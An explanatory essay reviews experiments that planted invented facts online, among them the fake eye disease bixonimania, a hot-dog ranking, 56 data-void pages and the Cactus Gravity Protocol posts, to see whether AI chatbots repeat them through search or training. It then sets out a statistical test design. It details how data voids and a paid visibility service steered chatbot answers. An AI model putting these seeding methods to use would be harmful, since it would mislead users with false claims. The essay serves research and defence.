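Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented an eye condition called bixonimania. It supposedly comes from the blue light of screens, makes the eyes sore and discolours the skin around them. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, a podcast interview, she explains that she wanted to show her students where language models get their information. Chris Stokel-Walker reported the experiment in Nature in April 2026. These are the main dates:

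| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 March 2024 | The team publishes blog posts about bixonimania |
| 13 April 2024 | Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini describe it as a real condition |
| 26 April 2024 | The first preprint (a paper that no reviewer has checked) appears |
| 6 May 2024 | The second preprint appears |
| 27 November 2024 | An article in the medical journal Cureus mentions bixonimania as real |
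| 30 March 2026 | Cureus retracts the article |
| 7 April 2026 | Nature publishes its report |
| 10 April 2026 | The preprint server withdraws the second preprint |

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* quotes the first chatbot answers from Nature's report. Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini said it was caused by too much blue light. In the same month, ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms might mean they had it.

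The team filled the preprints with clues for human readers. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser". The acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and the funders include the Sideshow Bob Foundation. At least one of the papers states outright that it is made up. The condition's name is also a clue, because doctors use "mania" for psychiatric conditions and would not normally use it for discoloured eyelids.

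The second preprint is *Bixonimania* (2024), by three invented authors, Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep. Its abstract looks much more sober than its acknowledgements. According to the abstract, 50 participants took part in a randomised trial, and one group spent twelve hours a day under blue light for four weeks. The abstract gives the light's wavelength as 500 to 700 nanometres, roughly the range from green to red. A reader who knew some physics could have noticed that this isn't blue, but someone who only skimmed the abstract might have missed it.

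Osmanovic Thunström says that when she described pink eyelids to the chatbots, they first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled these out and the conversation had turned to screens and blue light. When a question contained the name, the chatbots brought up the invented disease much more directly.

### Did the chatbots learn about it or look it up?

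Osmanovic Thunström's own explanation starts with training data from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2007 and whose archive developers use to train language models. She reasoned that a chatbot should eventually repeat text placed where Common Crawl would collect it, though she expected somebody to filter it out first.

The dates don't fit that explanation well, at least for the first answers. Copilot and Gemini described the condition 29 days after the blog posts appeared, which is very little time to collect a web page, train a model on it and release the model. Even Claude Fable 5.1 came out about two months after its training data ended. The experiments with training documents also suggest that a couple of blog posts would have little effect on a model trained on trillions of words.

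Web retrieval is much faster. Copilot was part of Microsoft's search engine Bing, so it could find a new page as soon as Bing had indexed it. In the interview, Osmanovic Thunström recalls that the chatbots picked up the blogs "immediately" and mentions that chatbots take in real-time information from the internet. Her account therefore includes both explanations, but retrieval is much more likely for April 2024.

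At first, the blog posts were enough to fool the chatbots. The fake preprints can't have caused the first answers, because the team posted them 13 and 23 days later, but they may have fooled the chatbots after that.

Gemini's answer is better evidence than the other early answer that a chatbot had found those posts, because nothing in the name "bixonimania" suggests blue light. A model that had never encountered the word could still have called it an intriguing and rare condition, since that description would suit almost any unfamiliar medical name. Some of the team's questions mentioned blue light without naming the disease. In those cases, the name itself is the better evidence, because a chatbot is very unlikely to have invented it independently. A control disease with an equally strange name would have shown how much the chatbots were guessing.

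By 2026, chatbots were inconsistent about whether bixonimania was real, and it was harder to tell where their answers came from. After two years, the blog posts, preprints and journal article had had time to enter the training data of new models, but they were also still on the web. Several chatbots began to give correct answers after the experiment became public. They may have done so because a web search for the name would now find articles about the hoax, or because the companies had changed their models.

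### What it did to the medical record

The Cureus article, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (2024), is a genuine study of dark circles under the eyes, known medically as periorbital melanosis, or POM. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra examined 250 patients at a hospital in India. In their discussion, they call bixonimania "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and say that research on the mechanism is under way. Their only source for the claim is an invented paper.

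Banchhor and colleagues found that patients with severe dark circles averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 hours for those with mild ones. They conclude that long screen time contributes to the problem, although a correlation like this doesn't show that screens cause dark circles. They then mention bixonimania, so a reader could take the invented disease as an explanation for a pattern in real patients.

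Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation in a peer-reviewed journal made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. That is plausible, but confirming it would require comparing chatbot answers from before and after November 2024.

The false statement stood in the journal for 16 months, and the second preprint stayed online for 23. The server withdrew the preprint by Izgubljenovic and colleagues, citing "fabricated and non-authentic content". Until then, the preprint's licence had allowed anyone to copy and redistribute it, so copies may remain.

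Bixonimania also now has a Wikipedia page, as Smithsonian magazine points out. The page should help people who look it up, but it spoils the name for further tests, as the published paper may have done for the wag.

### The hot-dog championship

The BBC journalist Thomas Germain tried something similar in February 2026 with a single page on his own website. He ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, put himself first and cited a championship in South Dakota that doesn't exist. In less than 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI-written summaries in Google's search results were repeating the ranking, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

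Nobody could plausibly have trained and released a new model in that time, so the chatbots must have found the page through a search. The test is weaker evidence about which chatbot is safest. Claude may have judged the page to be a joke, or its search may not have returned the page, and one topic isn't enough to tell which happened.

### Fifty-six topics with one page each

Systematic experiments followed later in 2026. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) studied data voids, the term misinformation researchers use for search topics about which the web contains little or nothing. Whoever writes about such a topic first therefore has hardly any competition.

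The team at New York University Abu Dhabi drafted 90 false claims and kept 56. Eleven used new terms, such as "Mandate Skew Index", a supposed measure of the gap between a party's share of the vote and its power in government. Some attached an invented detail to a real event, such as the claim that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. Others gave an outdated term a new meaning, renamed a familiar concept or described a conspiracy.

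For each claim, the researchers had ChatGPT write one web page of 700 to 1,000 words. They included several details, which they call trace markers, that a chatbot would be unlikely to guess. For example, the page about the red aircraft credits the idea to an invented Professor Benji Nato, whose name in an answer would suggest that the chatbot had drawn on the page.

Before publishing anything, the team checked that ChatGPT could find little or no information on the claims. As a baseline test, they also asked it the planned questions on 23 of the 56 topics. ChatGPT denied 17 of the claims and related the other six to existing concepts. In three of those six, it also made unsupported statements. The team did not run this baseline test on Gemini or Perplexity's Sonar Pro, so the results for those two depend more on the trace markers.

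Twenty-five days after publishing the pages, the researchers asked all three chatbots neutral, excited and sceptical versions of a question about each claim, and collected 504 answers. The chatbots used or cited the planted page in 156 answers, or 31%. In 144 of these, the chatbot used the page's content and linked to it. In seven, it listed the page as a source without using its content, and in five it used the content without a link.

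The result depended heavily on where the page was. These are the shares of answers in which it surfaced:

| Site | ChatGPT | Gemini | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established site (high visibility) | 38% | 78% | 52% |
| New site that Google had indexed (medium) | 43% | 14% | 30% |
| New site left for search engines to find (low) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Excluding the low-visibility pages, the overall rate was 42.3%. The 15 pages in the last row scored zero even though they were on the public web like the others. A chatbot that fails to repeat a seeded fact may never have come across it, so this is weak evidence that the chatbot can recognise a false claim.

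Visibility didn't explain all the differences between claims. A claim about the meaning of green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi appeared in all nine answers, while one from another page on the same established site, about phones sharing files by infrared, appeared in none. Guerra and colleagues estimate that differences between individual topics account for about 37% of the variation that remains after adjusting for visibility and the other factors they studied. An experiment with only one invented entity, such as bixonimania or the hot-dog ranking, could therefore have had very different results with another.

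The answers also changed from day to day. Depending on the chatbot, 66% to 77% of topics kept the same result throughout the last five days of questioning. The researchers had decided to wait until at least 80% of topics kept the same result from one run to the next, and then used that day's answers.

### Warnings and sceptical questions

Of the 149 answers that used a page's content, with or without a link, 40 (26.8%) included a warning or expressed doubt. The other 109 presented an invented claim from a single unknown page without reservation. A person using an ordinary search engine would at least have seen that there was only one result on the subject, which is easy to miss in a chatbot's summary.

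A user's scepticism helped only a little. The page appeared in 28% of answers to sceptical questions and 34% of answers to excited ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Among answers that used the page, 41% of those to sceptical questions included a warning, compared with 16% of those to neutral questions. ChatGPT gave warnings most often, but almost half of its answers to sceptical questions still lacked one.

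Guerra and colleagues conclude that choosing another chatbot or asking more sceptically wouldn't reliably protect a user. Their statistical tests rule out either choice doubling or halving the odds, but not smaller effects. They also found no benefit from features that are supposed to make chatbots more likely to use a page, although only ten pages lacked them.

### The Cactus Gravity Protocol

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, asked a similar question about websites where the public can post. They recorded which sites ten AI search tools cited and found that many of the most-cited ones accept posts from new accounts. Of 22 such sites they tested, 15 posed only low or moderate obstacles to newcomers. They then tested whether the tools would cite the researchers' own posts.

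They wrote about three subjects. The first was an invented engineering concept, the Cactus Gravity Protocol, which supposedly prevents 94.7% of bubbles in a spacecraft's fuel tank. The second was a real debate about whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, to which they added a made-up statistic from a made-up research firm. The third was an invented split keyboard said to reduce wrist pressure by 62.3%. The exact figures and the names of the invented institutions served as markers, much like Professor Nato.

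In the baseline test, the team asked all ten tools about each invented concept or product and calculated the share that made at least one specific factual claim. They accepted only subjects with a share below 0.05. A single tool making such a claim would have raised the share to 0.1, so a subject like the Cactus Gravity Protocol qualified only if none of the tools did. All ten tools already gave detailed answers about the debate about programmers, so there the researchers applied the same rule to the markers instead.

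In April 2026 they published one article on each subject on each of nine sites, 27 in all. They then put five questions about each subject to every tool, every day for a week. Eight of the ten tools cited the posts about the Cactus Gravity Protocol. The researchers calculated each tool's rates from the day it first cited a post, so the number of answers they counted also indicates when that happened:

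| Tool | First citation | Answers that cited a post | Answers that repeated a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | Day 1 | 86% | 66% |
| Grok | Day 1 | 94% | 53% |
| Google AI | Day 1 | 45% | 6% |
| Perplexity | Day 1 | 37% | 0% |
| Wenxin | Day 3 | 64% | 48% |
| Kimi | Day 4 | 65% | 50% |
| ChatGPT | Day 4 | 35% | 10% |
| Yuanbao | Day 7 | 100% (five answers) | 0% |
| Qwen and DeepSeek | None | – | – |

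The last two columns show that a tool can cite a post without repeating its claim. Perplexity cited the posts in more than a third of its answers without including any of the markers. Its citation rate was close to ChatGPT's, but a tester who looked only for the invented figures would have concluded that it never found the posts.

The other two subjects did much worse. Only three tools cited the posts about programmers, and three cited those about the keyboard. From the first citation onwards, the posts appeared in 63% of answers about the Cactus Gravity Protocol, 36% of those about the keyboard and 19% of those about programmers. Markers appeared in 32%, 5% and 4% of answers, respectively.

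These rates understate the gap because they exclude tools that never cited a post and, for the other tools, the days before their first citation. Over the whole week, the tools cited the posts 129 times for the invented concept, 31 times for the keyboard and 16 times for the debate. If each subject had about a third of the 1,004 answers, the rates would be roughly 39%, 9% and 5%.

A tool's resistance to planted posts can vary by subject. Qwen never cited the posts about the invented concept, but it cited posts on both other subjects on the first day. DeepSeek cited none of the posts in the first week. It may have filtered them out as unreliable, or its search may not have covered those sites, but the researchers couldn't tell which.

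Liu and colleagues repeated the test with ten more inventions, including a snack shop, a theme park and a television programme, and published three posts about each. Nine of the ten turned up in at least one tool's answers within a week. Of 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% contained a marker. The exception was a scented storage box, whose name the tools seem to have misread or rewritten before searching. The main result is much more convincing after the repeat because it no longer depends on one odd phrase about a cactus.

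### When there is nothing else to find

The Cactus Gravity Protocol most likely succeeded because a search for it could return only the tester's posts. An AI search tool typically turns the user's question into search terms, collects matching pages, ranks them and has a language model write an answer from the best ones. When the question contains a name that exists only in the tester's posts, any page that matches the name supports the seeded fact. The ranking step can filter out the posts as unreliable, but there are no better pages to replace them.

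A question about junior programmers brings up thousands of pages by other people. The tester's article has to outrank most of them to enter the model's context, where its made-up statistic competes with all the other figures. The model also learned a lot about programming jobs during training.

The keyboard and the protocol were both invented, but the keyboard did much worse. Most of the words in its full name, "Polar Coordinate Split Ergonomic Mechanical Keyboard", describe real keyboards that shops sell and reviewers discuss. Some of the questions also asked for comparisons or buying advice, which brings in other products. Liu and colleagues caution that the subjects differed in other ways, so they can't attribute the gap to a single cause.

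Bixonimania fits the same explanation. For questions that named the disease, the only relevant pages were the team's own. Questions that described its symptoms instead also matched conjunctivitis and allergies, and the invented disease came last.

Whether any other page addresses a claim seems to matter more than whether the name is new. In the data-void study, pages about new terms surfaced in 33% of answers, barely more than the 31% for all topics, according to the researchers' list of individual results. Pages that attached an invented detail to a recent event surfaced in 49%. Those topics were data voids too, because although plenty of people had written about the summit in New Delhi, nobody else had explained what green jackets there meant.

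Pages about conspiracies surfaced least often, in 19% of answers. Guerra and colleagues suggest that suspicious questions may make chatbots more cautious, but they didn't test this. They also didn't include well-covered topics for comparison, so their experiment can't show how much the lack of other coverage helped the pages surface.

In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked chatbots about false claims concerning real events, and the chatbots mostly debunked them. This is consistent with the results for invented entities, because false claims about real events tend to attract news reports and fact-checks that a search can find. But the tests were separate and asked different questions, so the difference in results can't be attributed entirely to what was on the web.

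The results suggest that a tester who plants invented entities will overestimate how easily the public can change a chatbot's answers about well-known subjects. The estimate may be closer for an obscure real subject, such as a small company or a little-known medical procedure, because there may be just as few pages to contradict a false claim about it.

### Most of these answers name their source

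The testers in the web studies left search on when they asked their questions, unlike the researchers who trained models on seeded documents. The chatbots' answers usually link to the planted page, as 144 of the 156 successes in the data-void study did. A link shows that the chatbot's search found the page, though it doesn't fully prove that every sentence above it came from there.

Gemini gave all five of the answers that used a page without linking to it. These answers look more like learning, but the pages were less than a month old, which again leaves very little time for training. The researchers had used ChatGPT-5.2 to write the pages, and later put their questions to a model of the same name. Unless OpenAI had changed that model's weights in between, it can't have been trained on the pages, because its training ended before it wrote them.

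The shortest delay was in a test by Liu and colleagues, who paid a company that sells visibility in AI answers $14 to publicise an invented imaging technique called PedoSAT. The company published 13 posts less than half an hour after the payment. An hour later, Doubao cited one of them and repeated some of the made-up details. Even Cursor's unusually fast updates to its Tab feature take longer.

Persistence can also be misleading. Eleven days after publication, Liu and colleagues deleted all 27 of their original articles and kept asking questions. Citations became less frequent but didn't stop, and Doubao cited the deleted posts about the Cactus Gravity Protocol on each of the next four days. The links to deleted pages suggest that the search system was still using stored copies or an out-of-date index, but a tester who looked only at the text of the answers could have mistaken this for a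 lasting change to the model.

None of these tests measured a change in a model's weights. Both research teams excluded attacks on training data, and the bixonimania and hot-dog tests relied on the answers of ordinary chatbots. A seeded page may enter the training data later, but these results can't show whether that happens.

### The ethics of seeding in public

Strangers, their chatbots and companies that collect training data can all find a false fact planted on a public website, whereas one in a laboratory model affects only the people running the experiment. Omar and colleagues avoided this problem by putting their invented diseases directly into prompts, but that method can't show what a chatbot will pick up from the web.

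Osmanovic Thunström says her team consulted physicians and patients to make the experiment as harmless as possible. The jokes in the preprints were another precaution, and also part of the test, because she wanted to see whether anyone would notice them. They protected people who read the papers properly, but not people who asked a chatbot about their eyes or read a journal article whose authors had apparently missed the jokes. Since the invented entity was a disease, someone who believed it was real might have worried about it or put off seeing a doctor about a real condition.

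The later studies chose safer subjects. Guerra and colleagues avoided medical advice and discarded an invented health regimen that might have hurt somebody who tried it. They opted their ChatGPT conversations out of OpenAI's training, didn't promote the pages and took them offline afterwards. But they designed the pages to look like real publications, with no notice that the content was invented. A notice would have protected visitors, but it would also have given the chatbots an obvious reason to reject the claims.

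Liu and colleagues excluded health, finance, politics and public safety, and deleted the posts from their own accounts within four weeks of each experiment. They could only ask for the purchased posts to be removed, because the company that sold them had published them from accounts the researchers didn't control. They also reported their findings to the companies behind all ten tools, six of which acknowledged them.

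One part of their study seems at odds with these rules. To compare websites, they posted conflicting claims about five real travel destinations. They say they avoided safety and medical claims in this part, but their summary of the posts includes petroleum pollution above a health threshold at one place and a risk of toxic gas at another. Such false claims could put off visitors and hurt residents. Using a made-up island would have avoided that risk, though it would not have tested how the tools handle a real but little-known place.

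Taking a page down doesn't necessarily remove its contents from the internet. Other sites may have copied it, and an archive such as Common Crawl may have collected it while it was online. Guerra and colleagues have also released the text of their pages in a public repository so that others can check the work, but this leaves 56 false stories where a future model might train on them, separate from the paper that explains they are false. Liu and colleagues are withholding the templates they used to write their posts, although their paper lists the names and figures they invented.

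Publishing the results can also help people who want to spread false claims. Liu and colleagues argue that it helps the people defending these systems more, because companies already sell help with visibility in AI answers. The researchers found 13 providers that advertise this service, and the $14 purchase shows that at least one delivered it once. This is a reasonable argument for publishing success rates and delays, but a weaker one for publishing detailed instructions, because the rest of the public can understand the risk without them.

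## Designing a test that can show learning from the public

None of the web experiments tested whether a later model learned from its pages during training. An outsider could test this by waiting for a new release and asking the model ordinary questions about a set of invented names. The test needs many names because a model's answers about any single name can be unusually good or bad for reasons unrelated to learning.

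### Forty names and ten foods

A random generator supplies 40 names for animals, and the tester replaces any that fail the baseline test.

The tester then lists ten foods, such as apples, clover, snails and rice, and draws one at random for each name. All 40 animals get a food, including those that nobody else will read about. The draw is random because a tester who chose the foods would tend to say that an invented seabird eats fish, and a model that had never read about the bird would tend to guess the same.

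A second random draw picks the 20 names to seed, and the other 20 become control entities. A tester who chose by hand might seed the names that sound most like real animals, so the two groups would differ before the test began.

The tester should release the 20 seeded facts through only one channel, such as web pages or chats, because with a mixture the tester couldn't tell which one worked. Comparing two channels requires another 20 names. The facts should also be harmless.

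### Questions, scoring and dates

Before seeding anything, the tester writes down the exact questions, the scoring rule, the models to test and the number of correct answers that will count as success. Someone who sets the scoring rule after reading the answers can find a reason to accept "grasses" when the correct answer is "clover". To prove later that the plan came first without revealing the names, the tester can publish a hash of the file, a short code that would change if anyone altered a word. Liu and colleagues had two people independently judge each doubtful answer, and counted unresolved disagreements as misses.

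For the main question, the tester lists all ten foods in shuffled order and asks which one the animal mainly eats. A refusal or an answer that names two foods counts as a miss. In a separate chat, the tester asks the same question without listing the foods, to find out whether an ordinary user would ever be told the fact. Only one of the two questions can be the main measure, because counting both would give the tester two chances to succeed by luck.

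Before seeding, the tester asks the current model the questions with search and memory off, using a new conversation each time. The tester also records the model's exact version, its published training cutoff and the date. Right after seeding, the tester asks the same version the same questions again. The facts can't be in its weights yet, so its score should stay near chance, and a jump would mean the facts are reaching it some other way. The decisive round comes months later, when the company releases a model with a cutoff after the seeding date. If the old version is still available, the tester questions both on the same day.

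Cutoff dates are too unreliable to replace that second round. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) note in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that OpenAI has acknowledged its training data may include material from after the official cutoff. A company may also have collected a site long before the cutoff, so a new model can miss a page that went online well before its cutoff date.

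### Seven out of twenty

If a model has no information about the seeded names, each answer has a 10% chance of matching the food that the tester drew. On average, two of the 20 will match. The probability of seven or more matches is

P(7 or more) = the sum, for k from 7 to 20, of C(20, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(20 − k) ≈ 0.0024,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k names out of 20. Luck alone would produce such a result about once in 420 tests.

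Five matches have a probability of 0.043, which would satisfy the usual 5% standard. But a tester will probably try several models, and with five models, the risk of at least one false alarm could be as high as 22% if five matches were enough. Requiring seven matches reduces that risk to at most 1.2%.

This calculation holds even if the model favours some answers. If it answers "apples" for every animal, each animal still had a one-in-ten chance of drawing apples, so the number of matches follows the same distribution. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that if somebody draws an item at random from N possibilities, independently of the model, the chance that the model ranks it in its top k is at most k/N. In their example, a news site adds a random nine-digit number to each article and later checks whether a model assigns that number a higher probability than the alternatives. The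 site doesn't need to know anything about the training data, because the randomness comes from its own draw.

Requiring seven matches makes the test less sensitive. A model that learns each seeded fact with probability 1/2 and guesses the rest will reach seven matches about 98% of the time, but this falls to 75% if the probability is 1/3 and 21% if it is 1/6. A tester looking for a small effect needs more names. With 100 seeded names and a threshold of 20 matches, the false-alarm rate is still about 0.2%, but the test detects learning at the 1/6 rate about 90% of the time.

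### A hundred answers about one animal

The test needs several invented animals. Asking about one animal 100 times would be less work, but all 100 answers would depend on a single random draw. Suppose the wag drew apples and the model answers "apples" every time. The model may have learned this from the public, or it may give the same answer for any unfamiliar African animal. In the second case, the draw had a one-in-ten chance of matching the model's answer, so the risk of a false alarm is 10% however often the tester asks. Repeated questions can establish the model's most common answer for each name, but each name should count only once.

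Cui and colleagues asked a model their questions about Heritage Pie 100 times, and compared its accuracy with the accuracy it would have had if other random combinations of ingredients and countries had been correct. The z-score was 15.78, which would correspond to an extremely small probability on a normal curve. But the pie's attributes were drawn from 6.25 million possible combinations, so the test can't justify a probability below 1 in 6.25 million. That is low enough for a watermark, whereas a single draw from ten foods couldn't justify a probability below 1 in 10.

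### What the control names catch

The calculated chance of a match holds only if the draw stayed secret and the scoring was fair, and scoring the controls helps check both. The controls were assigned foods too, but the tester never published them, so they should also produce about two matches. If they produce seven, the seeding can't be the cause. The answer key may have ended up on a public page, or the scorer may have been too generous.

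Controls can also reveal whether a model has learned a general association instead of individual facts. In 20 random draws, the most common food usually belongs to four or five animals. Sun and colleagues found that a surprising word from a training text can turn up in answers about other things, so a model might learn only that unfamiliar animals eat clover. It could then get four or five seeded names right without linking any particular animal to its food. It would also answer "clover" for the controls, so the tester should check which foods it gives for them as well as count the matches. Assigning each food to exactly two seeded names keeps one repeated answer from matching more than two, but slightly changes how the probabilities are calculated.

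If a new release is simply more willing to answer questions about unknown animals, the controls will show that change as well.

The main test should compare the seeded names' score with the 10% expected by chance, which is known exactly. Comparing the seeded names with the controls is a weaker test because the control score is also subject to luck. For example, suppose the seeded names produce seven matches and the controls produce two. If seeding had no effect, at least seven of those nine matches would still fall in the seeded group about 6% of the time.

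### When the test teaches the model

Each question about a control name sends that name to the provider. If the provider then trains on the conversation, the name is no longer new to the next model. Researchers can reduce this risk by opting out of training and never rating an answer.

The random draw limits the damage. The main question lists all ten foods, so it reveals the name but not which food is correct, provided the tester never tells the model that a guess was right. A later model could recognize all 40 names and still choose the right food only 10% of the time.

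Publishing the results does more harm to the test, because a model can then learn about the invented entity from the coverage. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked Harry Potter's name at random and could equally well have picked Leo Osborne. A model trained on none of the books would still assign their text a higher probability with "Harry Potter" in it, because its training data would include reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia pages about him. An invented animal can attract the same sort of coverage, as bixonimania did.

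If the tester publishes the names of the invented animals, a later model might know both what an animal eats and that it is fake. The tester should therefore keep the names private until the last round and separately record answers that call the animal a hoax. Alternatively, the tester could publish half of the names and save the rest for future models.

Copies on other sites cause less trouble. If a stranger repeats a seeded fact before the company collects its data, a match still shows that the fact originally came from the tester, since nobody else could have known the result of the draw. But it doesn't show which page the model learned it from.

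### Hidden searches and silent replacements

An outsider can't verify that turning off a chatbot's search setting stops it from searching. One check is to keep ten more names in reserve and publish their facts only after the company has released the new model, so that its weights can't contain them. If the chatbot gets four or more of the ten right, which would happen by luck about 1.3% of the time, it is probably searching. The late pages need enough time to reach search engines and should be as easy to find as the earlier ones. Taking down the original pages is a weaker check, because Doubao kept citing deleted posts for days.

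Companies can also replace the model behind a chatbot without telling anyone. Testing a dated version through an API reduces this risk, though the API version may differ from the one in the app. Asking the same unrelated questions in every round also helps, because a sharp change in the answers suggests that the model has changed.

### When nothing turns up

Two matches out of 20 is the number expected from guessing, but this result doesn't prove that the public can't teach the model. At 95% confidence, it rules out only that the model learned more than about a fifth of the facts. The company may have left the pages or chats out of the training data, or a filter may have removed them. The facts may have appeared too rarely, or the model may have learned and then forgotten them. If all 20 facts were on one website, excluding that site would have removed them all.

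A partial check is to ask the model about true but obscure facts that first appeared on the same site in the same month. If the model misses those too, its failure on the invented animals is weak evidence of how it treats false claims.

Experiments with copyright traps show how easily a dose can be too small. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) adapted an old trick of mapmakers and lexicographers by inserting computer-generated sequences at random places in public-domain books. Their partners trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on 3 trillion tokens that included those books. The researchers then compared the planted sequences with others generated the same way but never planted.

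They measured success by AUC, the probability that a detection method scores a randomly chosen planted sequence higher than a randomly chosen unplanted one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was only about 0.52 for 50-token sequences repeated 100 times in a book. It reached 0.748 for 100-token sequences repeated 1,000 times, and training went through the books twice, so each of those sequences appeared 2,000 times. Among these 100-token sequences, the more surprising ones were easier to detect.

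Larger models may need far fewer copies. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) studied hashes that happened to be in the training data of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights. The paper compared the probability BLOOM assigned to each hash with the probabilities it assigned to random strings of the same length. Detection was reliable for hashes that occurred more than about 90 times, and one of the longest hashes gave a strong signal after only 12 occurrences. In separate experiments with small models, adding ordinary training text weakened the signal, but the signal stayed strong when model size also increased.

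Repeating a trap passage risks having the copies removed as duplicates. When Cui and colleagues ran a standard filter against duplicate text, it removed about half of the identical trap passages. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) offers an alternative design that replaces exact copies with slightly different versions of one trap.

All of these doses concern strings of text, not answers to questions about a fact.

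### Reading the results

"High" in this table means a score that passes the threshold set in advance. Search and memory are off unless the table says otherwise.

| Seeded names | Control names | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High only with search on | Near chance | Web retrieval |
| High only on the account that supplied the facts | Near chance | A stored memory or earlier chat |
| High in the old model straight after seeding, on any account | Near chance | A hidden search |
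| High only in the new model, with the late names near chance | Near chance | A training update |
| High | High | A leaked answer key or faulty scoring |
| Familiar, but foods near chance | Equally familiar | Training on the test questions, or on a published list of names |
| Near chance | Near chance | No detectable learning, for any of the reasons above |

### What more access would settle

Membership inference would avoid the need to invent animals, but it has performed poorly on language models. It tries to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data, usually from the probability the model assigns to the text. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), almost no method achieved an AUC above 0.6. *CheckMIABench* (2026) compared texts a model had already been trained on with texts from later in the same data, and found no method significantly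 better than chance on models with up to 2.8 billion weights.

Stronger membership inference attacks help only somewhat. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to compare how a model treats the same text with and without having trained on it. Even then, the AUC stayed below 0.7 for models that went through their data once. For one small model, training twice on half the data raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. Outsiders can't use this method on a commercial model because they can't retrain it.

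*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful recent comparison of methods for detecting whether a model was trained on a text. It used the fully open OLMo 2 models and matched trained and untrained texts for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality. The best of 18 methods had an average AUC of 0.68. Deliberately mismatching the texts changed the AUC of some methods by as much as 0.42. A method can therefore appear to detect training when it is detecting a difference in date or subject between the two sets of texts.

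An AUC of 0.68 is little use for deciding whether a company trained on one particular page. *Excess Separability* (2026) explains that combining many weak signals works much better, which is another reason to use many names. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) combined results from 100 documents at a time without access to a model's probabilities. They asked the model for the next token in a document twice, once with related documents in the context and once without. Extra context tends to help a model predict unfamiliar text but interfere with its predictions of text it has memorised. On 11 open models, the method reached an AUC of 0.952 for telling whole datasets apart.

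The method didn't carry over to commercial models. Two versions of Claude usually replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text, which made their results unreliable. With Kimi and DeepSeek, material that the models had probably trained on scored much like material from 2026. Lau and colleagues also caution that questioning a model from the outside isn't enough to prove that a company trained it on specific data.

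Zhang and colleagues raise a more basic objection to ordinary membership inference. Measuring how often a method raises a false alarm requires knowing how the same model would behave if it had not been trained on the disputed text, and nobody outside the company can find that out. Random assignment avoids this problem because the 20 control names come from the same generator as the seeded names and differ only in that a random draw left them out. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) applies similar reasoning to real documents. The owner writes several versions with the same meaning but different hidden statistical patterns, publishes one, and later tests whether the model consistently assigns it a higher probability than the others. Such methods usually require the model's probabilities, which commercial APIs often withhold.

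A tester with access only to a chatbot can show that a seeded fact reached a new model's answers and that luck is a very unlikely explanation. The late names also make a hidden search unlikely, but they can't rule it out.

Open weights remove that doubt because the tester can run the model on a computer with no internet connection and keep the old version for as long as necessary. The tester can also read the probability the model assigns to each of the ten foods, which reveals learning too weak to change the model's answer.

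Open training data are most useful when the model shows no sign of having learned the facts. A search for the 20 names would show whether the pages were included, and how many times. Wei and colleagues could relate detection to the number of copies only because most of BLOOM's training data are public. If the names are there and the model still scores at chance, the pages were not excluded or filtered out. The remaining explanations are that there were too few copies, that the model forgot the fact, or that the question failed to elicit it.

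A provider's own logs could show which chats or pages entered each stage of training. But a company might have reasons to deny using that material, and *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how a model's owner could forge a plausible training log that leaves out a chosen item. Logs would be more convincing if an independent auditor could check them during training.
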